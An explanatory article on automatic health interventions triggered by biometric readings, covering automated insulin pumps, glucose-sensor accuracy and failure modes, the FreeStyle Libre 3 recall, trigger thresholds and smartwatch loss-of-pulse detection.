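# Automatic health interventions triggered by biometric readings

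## From tracking the body to acting on it

In an automatic health intervention, software acts on a person's body or affairs in response to a sensor reading, without a new human decision. Worn and implanted sensors now measure glucose, pulse and other signals around the clock, and software can use those readings to change a drug dose, call an ambulance or cancel a food order. Most experience so far comes from type 1 diabetes, where an algorithm uses readings from a glucose sensor to control an insulin pump.

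The Paradigm Veo, an insulin pump that the device maker Medtronic began selling outside the United States in 2009, was one of the earliest products of this kind. It received glucose readings from a sensor under the wearer's skin, and its only automatic intervention was to stop delivering insulin for up to two hours when a reading fell to a preset limit. For example, if the limit was 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the usual threshold for low glucose, and the wearer's reading fell that low overnight, an alarm would sound and the pump would stop delivering insulin even if the wearer slept through the alarm.

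Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues tested this on 247 people prone to low glucose at night (*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, 2013). For three months, 121 wore the Veo and 126 wore a pump and sensor without the automatic stop. The Veo group had 1.5 night-time lows per person per week, compared with 2.2 in the other group. Four people, all in the group without the automatic stop, had a severe low, meaning one that causes a coma or seizure or requires medical help. Four events are too few to conclude much about severe lows. Medtronic paid for the trial, and the researchers counted lows from sensor readings without checking them against separate blood measurements. Still, the main result is what one would expect from stopping insulin when glucose is low.

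Of the night-time stops, 43% lasted under five minutes, presumably because the wearer woke and restarted the pump. The pump stayed off for the full two hours on 1,444 occasions. A third of the readings were still below 70 mg/dL at the end of that time, and about a quarter were above 200 mg/dL two hours after the insulin resumed. Stopping the insulin helped on average, but it worked slowly and its effects continued after the pump restarted.

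### From diaries to sensors

People measured their bodies for centuries before any machine acted on the measurements. According to *Smartphone-based objective monitoring in bipolar disorder*, the physician Santorio Santorio (1561–1636) spent thirty years weighing everything he ate, drank and excreted, and invented a weighing chair for this. *Implementing 360° Quantified Self for childhood obesity* lists everyday examples of self-tracking, such as migraine diaries, food logs, menstruation diaries and children's growth charts. People began using computers to track themselves in the 1970s. In 2007 the writers Wolf and Kelly named the practice "quantified self", which *How Self-tracking and the Quantified Self Promote Health and Well-being* explains with their phrase "self-knowledge through numbers".

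Swan (2009), in *Emerging Patient-Driven Health Care Models*, defined quantified self-tracking as the regular collection of any data that can be measured about the self. She added that it may include charts and a feedback loop of introspection and self-experiment. In that loop, a person does everything after the measurement. For example, someone looks at a chart, suspects that coffee is affecting their sleep, and decides whether to drink less of it.

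Diabetes care also began with tracking. Personal glucose meters, which arrived in the 1970s, measured glucose in a drop of blood, and the patient then chose a dose. Continuous glucose monitors (CGMs), worn sensors that estimate glucose in the fluid under the skin every few minutes, have been available since 1999, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*. In 2006 Medtronic launched the first system to combine such a sensor with an insulin pump. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* identifies the Veo, launched in 2009, as the first device to suspend insulin automatically. Systems that adjust the background flow of insulin by themselves appeared in 2016, according to Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology*. These are generally called automated insulin delivery systems.

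Glucose sensors are now also sold to self-trackers. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Dexcom's Stelo, the first glucose sensor available in the US without a prescription. A year later the ring maker Oura let users see Stelo readings beside their sleep and stress data (Gonzales, 2026, *5 Diabetes Tech Gadgets Showing How AI Is Changing Glucose Monitoring*). Much the same technology now serves people who are curious about how lunch affects their glucose and people whose insulin pumps act on the readings overnight, so an error of the same size can have very different consequences for different users.

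### What insulin does, and why the timing is awkward

Insulin is a hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the tissues that use or store it. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, so the person has to take it for life. Before the discovery of insulin in the early 1920s, the disease was always fatal. A pump supplies a steady background flow, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or high readings.

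Too much insulin drives glucose down, and the brain, which depends on glucose, suffers first. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (Elleri, Dunger and Hovorka, 2011) notes that two to four hours of low glucose, as measured by a sensor, may lead to a seizure. Low glucose (hypoglycaemia) can also cause a dangerous heart rhythm. *Cardiac implications of hypoglycaemia in patients with diabetes* (Hanefeld, Duetting and Bramlage, 2013) describes one way this happens. The body releases adrenaline, potassium in the blood falls, and the heart takes longer to reset electrically between beats. The paper also reproduces the glucose readings from the last night of a patient who died in bed while wearing an early monitor, which stored its readings but was not connected to anything that could have stopped the insulin. After correction doses of insulin, the patient's glucose began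 to drop steeply just past midnight and fell below 30 mg/dL shortly after two.

A massive overdose of insulin can kill within hours. Ordinary low blood sugar at night may also kill, but how often is much less certain. Hanefeld and colleagues concede that no one has truly documented a causal link between acute lows and death. The case reports are weaker evidence because they show only that a low came before a death.

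Many people sleep through low glucose because they never get the warning symptoms. A healthy body responds to falling glucose by releasing glucagon, a hormone that raises it, and adrenaline, which also causes noticeable symptoms. People with type 1 diabetes lose the normal glucagon response within about five years of diagnosis, and sleep weakens much of the remaining response. Bruttomesso and colleagues put the share with impaired awareness of lows at 20–40%. In a small monitoring study of such people, *Electrocardiograpic responses during spontaneous hypoglycaemia in people with type 1 diabetes*, eight participants had 35 lows between them and felt no symptoms in 27. Their night-time lows lasted 82 minutes on average, compared with 46 minutes during the day.

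Too little insulin causes harm more slowly than too much. Glucose rises, the body burns fat instead, and the acids this produces (ketones) build up into ketoacidosis, which is fatal if untreated, typically over days. The danger comes sooner with a pump, because it holds only rapid-acting insulin and leaves no long-acting reserve in the body, so a long interruption can make someone seriously ill within a day. A two-hour pause is short by comparison. No one in the Veo trial developed ketoacidosis, and Elleri and colleagues found only mild glucose rebounds and minimal ketones in earlier studies of temporary stops. There is good reason to automate pauses before doses, since a needless pause usually leads to some hours of high glucose, while a needless dose may cause a seizure.

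A pump cannot take back insulin it has delivered. The insulin goes into the tissue under the skin and takes time to reach the blood, with a delay that Elleri and colleagues put at 30 to 100 minutes. When the Veo stops at two o'clock, it withholds the next two hours' insulin, but the insulin it delivered at one o'clock is still being absorbed. Engineers call this remainder "insulin on board", and it largely explains why glucose was still low at the end of a third of the two-hour stops. Some experimental systems carry glucagon as an antidote, but Elleri and colleagues conclude that it cannot be fully relied on to reverse an overdose. Sugar by mouth works well, but the person has to be awake to swallow it.

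### The loop

Every system of this kind has the same four parts. A sensor takes a reading. A trigger, which may be a simple threshold or the output of a model, determines whether the reading calls for action. A controller sets the type and size of the action, and an actuator carries it out. The sensor then measures the body's response. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because the result of each action feeds into the next reading.

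The Veo has a very simple controller that can only stop the flow of insulin. Later systems recalculate the flow every 1 to 15 minutes and can raise or lower it, and a supervisory module may cap the rate or suspend delivery. Instead of a pump, the actuator could be a phone that calls an ambulance, or a shopping account that a language-model agent (a large language model working through software tools) can use to cancel a dinner order.

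The wearer is also part of the loop. Their body responds to the intervention, and they eat, exercise, replace the sensor and answer alarms. In most present systems, they also announce meals so that the software can allow for the coming carbohydrate. A system that needs these announcements is a hybrid closed loop, and one that doesn't is a fully closed loop. In both, a person can change the outcome by acting, or by failing to act when the software depends on it.

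### Five degrees of automation

What matters most about a given system is how far it goes before it needs a person. Five degrees cover the ground.

| Degree | Example | If the person sleeps through it |
|---|---|---|
| Show a reading | An over-the-counter glucose sensor without alarms | The number sits on the phone |
| Raise an alert | A prescription sensor with a low-glucose alarm | The alarm sounds and the insulin keeps flowing |
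| Propose an action | A pump that recommends a bolus | The pump gives no bolus |
| Act unless stopped | The Veo's automatic stop | The pump stops the insulin |
| Act without asking | An implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm | The shock comes all the same |

The big step is between the third degree and the fourth. From the fourth degree on, a lack of response counts as consent instead of refusal, so the system can act on a person who is asleep and unable to object.

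Autonomy varies by action, though, so one device can work at several degrees of it at once. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G adjusts basal insulin automatically, but when glucose is at 150 mg/dL or more it may only recommend a bolus, which the user has to accept, according to *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes*. That division makes sense because a bolus puts a lot of insulin under the skin at once, while a change to the basal flow is small and the next calculation can correct it.

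The five degrees condense a much older scale. In 1978 the engineers Sheridan and Verplank laid out ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts while ignoring the human altogether. At their fifth level the computer acts if the human approves. At the sixth it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, who reprints the list, thinks it has done harm, since a single line from human control to computer control implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He would rather treat them as two separate dimensions and aim for high levels of both. (Sheridan himself later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken his levels.)

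Shneiderman has a point that the degree of automation doesn't determine how much control the wearer keeps. A pump may change its output hundreds of times a day and still have a working stop button, while a much simpler device may have none. But he accepts that his remedy has limits, and he lists pacemakers and implanted defibrillators among the devices that must act too fast for any human intervention. Insulin delivery falls somewhere in between. There is time to intervene, often an hour or more, but the person who could do so may be unconscious.

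### Advice, fixed rules and "AI"

Automatic advice differs from automatic action even when both use the same calculation. If software calculates a dose of four units of insulin and a person reads the number and injects it, that person still decides whether to take the dose. They may accept the number out of habit, a problem covered in the section on override, but they have a chance to notice if it is absurd. Product labels don't reliably distinguish advice from action. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes a voice application that provided "autonomous basal insulin management" for adults with type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. If the patients still injected the doses themselves, the application gave them advice, even if it calculated the doses autonomously.

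Automatic systems also differ in whether people wrote their rules or a model learned its behaviour from data. *Ramadan fasting and type 1 diabetes* describes a written rule, used by Tandem's Basal-IQ pump software. The pump stops insulin when it predicts glucose below 80 mg/dL within the next 30 minutes. It restarts insulin once the glucose trend reverses, and can withhold it for at most two hours in any two and a half. Although the rule relies on a forecast, anyone can check afterwards whether the pump followed it. *Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes a program that learned insulin dosing by reinforcement learning, trying regimens on a model of patients and keeping those that scored well. No engineer wrote the resulting policy, so checking it means testing it across many cases.

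The line between following a fixed formula and learning one is a little blurry. The 670G keeps recalculating the wearer's total daily insulin from recent use, so its behaviour changes over time without anyone adjusting the settings. But it only updates one number in a fixed formula, which is still far from learning the formula itself.

Much of what companies and journalists present as AI in this field is conventional control software. Gonzales lists five glucose and insulin products under a headline about AI, then concedes that they are not all "AI devices" in the marketing sense. The two main families of insulin controller that Elleri and colleagues described in 2011 come from ordinary control engineering, which factories used long before anyone wore an insulin pump. Conventional software has known failure modes and a long record of testing, which are advantages in a device that can cause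 a seizure. Because insulin pumps use this kind of software, their good results are weak evidence for a language model that reads the same sensor.

### Accuracy, autonomy and override

Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software acted on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. Boeing left the software out of the user manual, and pilots weren't trained to switch to manual control. Two aircraft crashed. An insulin pump is a much simpler machine, but the same questions apply to it. It too may depend on one sensor, and its users need to know what the software does and how to take manual control.

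Automatic interventions raise questions of accuracy, autonomy and override. Accuracy concerns how far a reading can be from the truth, especially at low glucose values, where an error does most damage. Autonomy concerns which actions software may take on such a reading without a new human decision, and who agreed to that. Override depends on a person knowing that the system is acting, understanding how to stop it and having enough time for the stop to make a difference. Once insulin is under the skin, that time may run out before the alarm sounds.

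## How accurate the glucose reading is

A CGM's sensor is a thin filament in the fluid under the skin (the interstitial fluid), and glucose gets there by diffusing out of small blood vessels. Software turns an electrical current from the filament into an estimate of blood glucose.

### From a current to a number

Most sensors use an enzyme called glucose oxidase. In Abbott's FreeStyle Libre, which *Use of a Continuous Glucose Monitor to Determine the Glycaemic Index* describes, the enzyme sits in the electrode itself, and its reaction with glucose produces the signal. More glucose gives a larger current. In simplified form, the software then calculates:

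glucose = (current − background current) ÷ sensitivity

Sensitivity is the extra current that the sensor produces for each extra mg/dL of glucose. If the software assumes 0.1 nanoamps per mg/dL and the current is 10 nanoamps above background, the software reports 100 mg/dL. If the sensor's true sensitivity is only 0.09, the real value is about 111, and every later reading will also be a tenth too low until someone recalibrates or replaces the sensor.

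Many current sensors come calibrated from the factory, so the user never checks this conversion. Pemberton, Andrews and colleagues, in *International clinical opinion on transparency, standardisation, and calibration alignment*, explain that each manufacturer trains its conversion software on its own collection of past blood measurements, so two sensors can both work as designed and still give different readings. In *Glucose values from the same continuous glucose monitoring sensor significantly differ*, 18 patients at a Japanese hospital each scanned a single Libre sensor with two readers, one running the first generation of Abbott's algorithm and the other the third, and got significantly different values.

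### Why the reading lags

Glucose takes time to move from blood into the surrounding fluid. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* gives this delay as 5 to 15 minutes, and Sinha, McKeon and colleagues (2017) note in *A Comparison of Time Delay in Three Continuous Glucose Monitors* that the instrument adds some delay. *Myths and methodologies* reports an average lag of five to six minutes in healthy adults, but about two minutes for recent models. A specialist blog post, Diabettech's *It’s ATTD again, and here’s another CGM accuracy study…*, cites three and a half minutes for Dexcom's G7 and just under two for the FreeStyle Libre 3.

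Some of that improvement probably comes from software. According to Diabettech, the Libre 3 app extrapolates from the sensor's signal to estimate what a finger-prick would show now. This should work well while a trend continues and less well when the trend changes.

Sensor lag hardly matters when glucose is steady. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a reading that is ten minutes late shows 85 mg/dL when the blood is already at 65. A two-minute lag would reduce that error from 20 mg/dL to 4. When glucose is rising, the sensor reads too low. Injected insulin takes much longer to reach the blood than the sensor takes to register a change, so the sensor is now the smaller source of delay in an insulin loop.

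### MARD

Manufacturers and researchers usually sum up a sensor's accuracy as its mean absolute relative difference, or MARD. They take a series of sensor readings, pair each one with a blood measurement from about the same time, and average the percentage gaps:

MARD = (100% ÷ n) × Σ ( |sensor − reference| ÷ reference )

Here n is the number of pairs. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a reading 10% too high counts the same as one 10% too low. A lower MARD is better, but MARD leaves out whether the readings were too high or too low, and these invented readings show why that matters (glucose in mg/dL).

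| Reference | Sensor A | A's error | Sensor B | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 56 | −12.5% | 72 | +12.5% |
| 120 | 135 | +12.5% | 135 | +12.5% |
| 160 | 140 | −12.5% | 180 | +12.5% |
| 240 | 270 | +12.5% | 270 | +12.5% |
| MARD | | 12.5% | | 12.5% |
| Average error, keeping the sign | | 0% | | +12.5% |

Sensor A errs evenly in both directions, so its errors partly cancel over a day. Sensor B always reads high, so anyone who doses from it will tend to take too much insulin. It shows 72 mg/dL when blood glucose is 64, so an alarm or automatic pump stop set at 70 would not trigger.

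MARD also averages good sensors with bad ones, so a low overall figure doesn't guarantee that each wearer's sensor is accurate. In *A Prospective Multicenter Assessment of the Accuracy and Safety*, 71 adults wore the Yuwell CT3, a Chinese sensor, on the arm and the abdomen. The overall MARD was good, at 9.1%, but about one sensor in eleven had a MARD above 20%.

Acanfora, Pedone and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Mean Absolute Relative Difference (MARD)* that MARD ignores the timing, direction and clinical consequences of errors. They think it is still used out of inertia and because a single percentage is easy to calculate and explain. Pemberton and colleagues say no one has set a clear MARD threshold at which a sensor becomes safe for dosing.

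### Error grids

An error grid is a chart for judging sensor errors by the treatment they would cause. It plots the sensor value against the reference value and is divided into zones. In the Clarke grid, one of the most widely used, zone A holds readings that would lead to the right treatment, either because they are within 20% of the reference or because both values are low. Readings in zone B are further from the reference but would do little harm. Those in zone C would lead to needless treatment, those in D would hide a high or low that needs treating, and those in E would lead to the opposite of the right treatment, such as insulin for someone whose glucose is already low.

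The same percentage error can fall in different zones. A reading of 210 when the true value is 300 is 30% too low and falls in zone B, because the person would still see that their glucose is high. A reading of 78 when the true value is 60 is 30% too high and falls in zone D, because the person would not see that their glucose is low.

Researchers often report the share of readings in zones A and B together, which is an easy test to pass. *Toward standardized continuous glucose monitoring validation* lists a trial of the Sinocare iCan i3 in which 98.8% of readings fell in those two zones, although the sensor's MARD was 17.2%. The newer surveillance error grid grades risk more finely, on a colour scale from green to red.

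Error grids also may not reveal a consistent bias. No reading from either invented sensor is more than 20% out, so they all fall in Clarke's zone A, and the grid doesn't distinguish the even sensor from the one that always reads high. The grid rates each reading separately, which suits a person who checks a meter before lunch. But an insulin pump acts on hundreds of readings in a row, so the effects of small errors in the same direction add up. For a pump, the average signed error is at least as important as the MARD or the grid.

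### Recent figures

The best-known sensors have a MARD of about 8% in large trials against a laboratory analyser, according to *Blood glucose monitoring devices for type 1 diabetes* for the Libre 3 and *Toward standardized continuous glucose monitoring validation* for the Dexcom G7. Two newer studies tested the Libre 3 in harder conditions. *Discrepancies between current displayed and auto‐logged glucose values in FreeStyle Libre 3* (Witthauer, Mendez and colleagues, 2025) uses data from clinic sessions in which staff deliberately raised and lowered glucose. *Accuracy and Reliability of Intermittent Scanning and Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* covers people in diabetes emergencies.

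| Sensor and setting | Reference | Overall MARD | Low glucose | High glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libre 3, 108 people | Laboratory, venous blood | 7.8% | – | – |
| Libre 3, 24 adults, induced swings | Finger-prick | 9.7% | Least accurate below 70 | Most accurate above 180 |
| Libre 3, diabetes emergencies | Bedside meter | 10.6% | 12.6% below 70 | 7.1% above 250 |
| Dexcom G7, over 300 people | Laboratory analyser | About 8.2% | – | – |
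| Yuwell CT3, 71 adults | Venous blood | 9.1% | Off by 6.4–8.3 mg/dL at 40–80 | 7.5–8.1% at 301–400 |
| Sinocare iCan i3, 36 people at home | Finger-prick | 17.2% | – | – |

The Libre 3's MARD ranges from 7.8% to 10.6% depending on who tested it and how. Sinocare's varies even more. In *Performance, Safety and Usability of a Third-Generation Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, a trial of a Sinocare sensor in children, the MARD against venous blood was 8.9%, about half the figure from home use. A one-point difference between two brands in separate trials is therefore very weak evidence that one is more accurate.

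The choice of reference explains some of this, because glucose levels vary with where the blood is drawn. Pemberton and colleagues report that in type 1 diabetes, glucose in fingertip blood differs from glucose in vein blood by about 10% on average, with a gap of around 5% at rest and up to 30% when glucose rises quickly after a meal. A sensor that matches one perfectly will therefore appear inaccurate against the other. The error also depends on how fast glucose is changing. In the trials that manufacturers submit to regulators, glucose typically changes by about 0.8 mg/dL a minute, which is slower than in much of everyday life, so those trials may underestimate the error.

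Having the same people wear several sensors at once avoids many of these problems. In the trial that Witthauer and colleagues drew on, 24 adults with type 1 diabetes wore a Libre 3, a Dexcom G7 and a Medtronic Simplera in parallel. According to the blog Diabettech, the Libre 3 and G7 tended to read higher than the laboratory analyser, and the Simplera lower. Another weakness of the trial, according to the blog, is that it used the Libre 3's logged values, which Abbott's software smooths afterwards, instead of the values a user sees at the time.

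Displayed glucose values are, on average, only slightly less accurate than logged ones. Witthauer and colleagues found a mean absolute relative difference (MARD) of 10.1% for displayed values and 9.7% for logged values. The two values differed by more than 10 mg/dL in about a tenth of pairs, and in 2.9% of pairs the screen showed a low that the log did not. Manufacturers haven't disclosed which values automated insulin systems use, so a pump may be acting on slightly different numbers from the ones its wearer sees.

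Low readings deserve the most suspicion. At a true glucose of 62 mg/dL, a 12.6% error is almost 8 mg/dL, nearly enough to raise the reading to the usual alarm threshold of 70. The evidence is also thinnest for low readings. Only 56 of the 977 Libre 3 readings in the emergency study had a reference value below 70. *Myths and methodologies* cites a meta-analysis that found CGMs poor at detecting lows.

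Systematic differences between sensor brands also distort time in range, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, which is the usual measure of success in diabetes care. Pemberton and colleagues report differences of up to 10% in time in range when the same person wears different sensors. Across trials of automated insulin delivery, final time in range differed by up to about 13%, while HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over several months, differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Pemberton and colleagues accept that the dosing algorithms may explain part of the mismatch. But an algorithm can't detect a steady bias in its only sensor, and when that sensor also supplies the trial's results, they have the same bias, so HbA1c is needed as an independent check.

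### How a sensor fails

Trial averages reveal little about the nights when a reading is badly wrong. Acanfora and colleagues list several causes of such errors, and each leaves a different pattern.

Pressure on the sensor is the most awkward source of error for a system that works overnight. When someone rolls onto their sensor, the weight squeezes the tissue and restricts the supply of fresh glucose to the filament. The reading drops, sometimes steeply, and recovers after they move. This can look just like a real low, and a pump such as the Veo would stop the insulin. Early sensors often gave false lows, from pressure or other causes. According to *Commercial and Scientific Solutions for Blood Glucose Monitoring*, when the first FreeStyle Libre reported a value under 60 mg/dL, the true value was between 81 and 160 about 40% of the time.

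A new sensor is also less accurate while the tissue settles around it. In the emergency study, the MARD was 13.6% on the first day and 10.4% after that. The difference was smaller for one set of hospital patients in *The Role of Remote Glucose Management Using Real-time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems*, where the MARD was 13.9% on the first day and 13.5% over the next six days.

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the sensor ages. The emergency study found no sign of it, as MARD stayed steady from the second day to the last. This is reassuring about average accuracy, but sensors that fail early are missing from the later figures, which can make accuracy look better than it is. In the home trial, only 77.1% of the Sinocare sensors lasted the full 15 days.

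Some drugs interfere with the reading because the sensor's electrode responds to more than glucose. Paracetamol (acetaminophen) and vitamin C can both react at the electrode and add to the current, so the reading comes out too high. The effect varies by model. Paracetamol can raise readings on Medtronic's Guardian sensors at ordinary doses, while the Dexcom G6 and G7 tolerate up to a gram every six hours. Paracetamol didn't affect the first FreeStyle Libre, but high doses of vitamin C can raise Libre readings. These errors are dangerous in an automatic system because a falsely high reading can make it deliver too much insulin. *Dynamic Interference Testing* says that users of the Libre 2 and the G6 also regularly see differences between sensor and blood meter readings that nobody can explain clinically.

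When staff in the clinic sessions opened the Libre 3 app, it showed an error message instead of a glucose value 3.9% of the time. Witthauer and colleagues found that glucose was on average 92 mg/dL higher during these errors than during successful checks, and that it was changing faster. Few errors occurred during lows, but readings were most likely to be missing when a person would most want to know whether to correct a high.

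### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

Manufacturing faults are harder to notice than any of these, because the sensor can seem to work normally for days. Abbott (2025) announced on 24 November that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were giving incorrectly low readings. The company had found the problem in internal testing and traced it to one of several production lines. It said it had fixed the cause but did not describe it. The line had made about 3 million sensors for the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half of them had already expired or been used.

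A person who trusts a false low reading may eat sugar they don't need, or skip or delay insulin. A pump using the same sensor would also withhold insulin. If the sensor reads low for days, ketoacidosis could develop.

By 14 November, Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide. Of these, 57 events and none of the deaths were in the US. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. In February the agency classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category. It told users to check their serial numbers, throw away affected sensors and use a blood glucose meter whenever a reading didn't match their symptoms.

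Those figures count reports, which don't establish cause. Abbott calls the events "potentially associated" with the fault, while the FDA says "associated". People with diabetes also have severe highs and lows while wearing accurate sensors. To attribute a particular death to a false reading, an investigator would need the sensor's record, blood measurements from the same hours and an account of what the person ate and injected. Neither notice includes these details or the number of injured people who were using an automated pump.

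The true number could also be higher. Someone who reached hospital with ketoacidosis in September had little reason to suspect their sensor, and might never have reported it. The 124 extra injuries between November and January may be new cases, or older ones that people recognised after reading Abbott's letter.

The counts also don't give a reliable rate. Fifty-seven reports from roughly 1.5 million used US sensors would be one for every 26,000, but Abbott's estimate of 1.5 million includes sensors that expired unused. Most of the reports came from other countries, and neither notice gives the number of sensors there. Abbott's own tests did confirm that faulty sensors left the factory.

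A year earlier, in July 2024, Abbott (2024) had warned of the opposite fault: a small number of Libre 3 sensors from three lots might read falsely high, which could lead people to take insulin they didn't need. Designers of automatic systems can't assume that a faulty batch of sensors will err in the safer direction.

### Wearers without diabetes

People who wear a CGM out of curiosity are often looking for small differences, which are easily lost in the sensor's error. *Continuous glucose monitor overestimates glycemia* compared sensor readings with finger-prick samples in 15 volunteers, who had a series of test drinks and foods on separate visits. The sensors read higher than the finger-pricks before eating and showed a larger rise afterward. Adjusting the sensor data reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Because the bias varied between people and between test meals, no single correction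 would work for everyone. If a wearer ranks breakfasts by their glucose peaks, the ranking may partly reflect sensor error.

Population studies have the same problem. In the Framingham Heart Study, 560 adults with normal glucose wore a Dexcom G6 Pro for at least a week without seeing the readings. *Defining Continuous Glucose Monitor Time in Range in a Large, Community-Based Cohort* reports that they spent about three hours a day above 140 mg/dL. Healthy people may well go above 140 more often than wellness apps imply, but sensor error could account for some of those hours.

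*Continuous glucose monitoring using the FreeStyle Libre Pro iQ* reports that, among people without the antibodies that signal early type 1 diabetes, average glucose was 11.6 mg/dL higher in a group wearing the Dexcom G6 than in a similar group wearing the Libre Pro iQ. The comparison would be stronger if each person had worn both sensors, but the Libre readings also agreed better with participants' HbA1c, which suggests that the Dexcom was reading high. Software that cancelled a dinner order whenever glucose passed 140 mg/dL could therefore treat two healthy people differently because they had bought different brands.

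All of these sensors reach the fluid under the skin. In February 2024 the FDA warned consumers not to use smartwatches or smart rings that are claimed to measure glucose without piercing the skin, and said it had not authorised any such device. The warning didn't apply to watches and phones that only display readings from an authorised CGM, as Oura's app does with the Stelo.

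## When a reading is enough to trigger an action

A trigger turns an uncertain reading into a decision to act or not. One that is too sensitive stops insulin that someone needed or sends an ambulance to a person who is asleep, while one that isn't sensitive enough misses emergencies. A more accurate sensor reduces both kinds of error, but with any given sensor, designers usually have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

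### Ways to build a trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed threshold, such as the Veo's stop at 70 mg/dL. It is easy to understand and test. Its main fault is that it acts late, when insulin already in the body is still lowering glucose. A reading that hovers around the threshold could also switch the pump off and on repeatedly, so designers often require a somewhat higher reading before the pump resumes insulin delivery.

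A predictive trigger acts when the software forecasts that the reading will soon cross the threshold. The simplest forecast extends the current trend in a straight line:

predicted glucose = current glucose + (rate of change × minutes ahead)

If glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 1.5 a minute, the forecast for 30 minutes later is 65. A pump that acts on this forecast can stop the insulin almost half an hour before the Veo would. But the forecast multiplies any error in the rate by 30. If glucose is actually falling by only 0.5 a minute, it will still be 95 in half an hour, and the pump will have stopped the insulin unnecessarily.

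A trigger can also require the signal to stay past the threshold for a set time. This filters out brief errors, such as a burst of electrical noise, but not lasting ones, such as a sensor that reads low for days. It also delays the action, which is dangerous in some emergencies. The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest drops by 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation, according to *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025).

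Requiring two sensors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If each gives a false alarm on 1% of nights and their errors are unrelated, both will do so together on only one night in 10,000. But if each detects 90% of real events, both will detect only 81%. In practice, errors are often related. When a watch is lying on a bedside table, its optical sensor detects no pulse and its motion sensor detects no movement, just as in a cardiac arrest. To train their software to tell the difference, Demirel, Akay and colleagues (2026) recorded about four hours of data from watches that nobody was wearing, as described in *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse*.

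Finally, the device can check in with the person before it acts. This works well for cardiac arrest because people lose consciousness within seconds, so a failure to respond is a symptom. It works much less well for low glucose at night, when a person who doesn't respond may just be asleep.

### How sure is sure enough?

How much certainty a trigger needs depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, given everything the sensors show. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a real event and *C* the cost of acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. The average gain from acting is then:

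pB − (1 − p)C

Acting is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means pB must be greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranging gives the rule:

act when p > C ÷ (B + C)

If responding to a real event does as much good as responding to a false alarm does harm, the action is justified only if the event is more likely than not. If it does nine times as much good, a 10% chance is enough.

In an invented example, preventing a low by stopping insulin at night is worth 4 points, and a needless pause loses 1 point because it causes a few hours of high glucose. The pump should then stop insulin when the chance of a real low is above 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. Even a poor sensor can meet that standard. About 40% of the first FreeStyle Libre's readings under 60 mg/dL were false lows, but a pause would still have been justified if most of the rest were real.

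The same sensor would not justify an automatic dose. If correcting high blood sugar does 1 point of good and giving insulin to someone who doesn't need it does 9 points of harm, the chance that the dose is needed has to be at least 90%. A needless pause in insulin also does more harm the longer it lasts, because of the risk of ketoacidosis. The certainty required to justify a pause therefore rises with time, which is a good argument for a limit like the Veo's two hours.

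For an ambulance, the benefit can be measured in lives. Shah and Sunshine report that in Seattle and the surrounding county, 20% of people survive a witnessed cardiac arrest, compared with 4% for an unwitnessed one. If an automatic call closed that whole gap, it would save 0.16 lives per real arrest. Suppose one false call in 1,000 leads to a death because the ambulance was needed elsewhere, so *C* is 0.001. The threshold is then 0.001 ÷ 0.161, or about 0.6%. On these numbers, the watch should call even if 99% of its calls are false.

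The 0.16 is a generous estimate of the benefit, though, because a bystander can start chest compressions and open the front door, and a watch can't. If the benefit is a quarter as large, the threshold rises to 2.4%. The figure for the harm of a false call is a guess, and it leaves out money, wasted staff time and the distress of having paramedics break in.

The rule also requires a true probability, and a model's confidence score may not be one. In the data that Demirel and colleagues collected, people had no pulse at the wrist for 1.4 of about 20 hours, or 7% of the time. Most people will wear a watch for years without a cardiac arrest. A model trained on such data could give a score of 50% when the real chance of cardiac arrest is tiny, unless its designers correct for how rare cardiac arrests are.

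### From a pulse of light to a phone call

Google's Loss of Pulse Detection, which runs on the Pixel Watch 3 and 4, combines several of these triggers and is off by default. The back of the watch shines green light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels and changes that amount, so the signal rises and falls with the pulse. Watches already use this method, called photoplethysmography, to measure heart rate.

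Shah and Sunshine describe three tests. First, the pulse signal must drop suddenly by a large amount while the arm is still. A machine-learning model then uses the optical and motion data to estimate the probability that the pulse has really stopped. If that probability is high enough, the watch switches on additional lights and light sensors to look for a weak pulse that the green light may have missed. The first test uses sensors that are normally running, so the feature uses little battery until something looks wrong.

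If the signal passes all three tests, the watch vibrates and shows a message with a button marked "I'm OK". According to Google's *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), this lasts 15 seconds, and the watch dismisses the message if it detects movement or a pulse. Otherwise it starts a 20-second countdown with a loud sound. Moving the wrist doesn't stop the countdown, so the wearer has to tap an X to cancel it.

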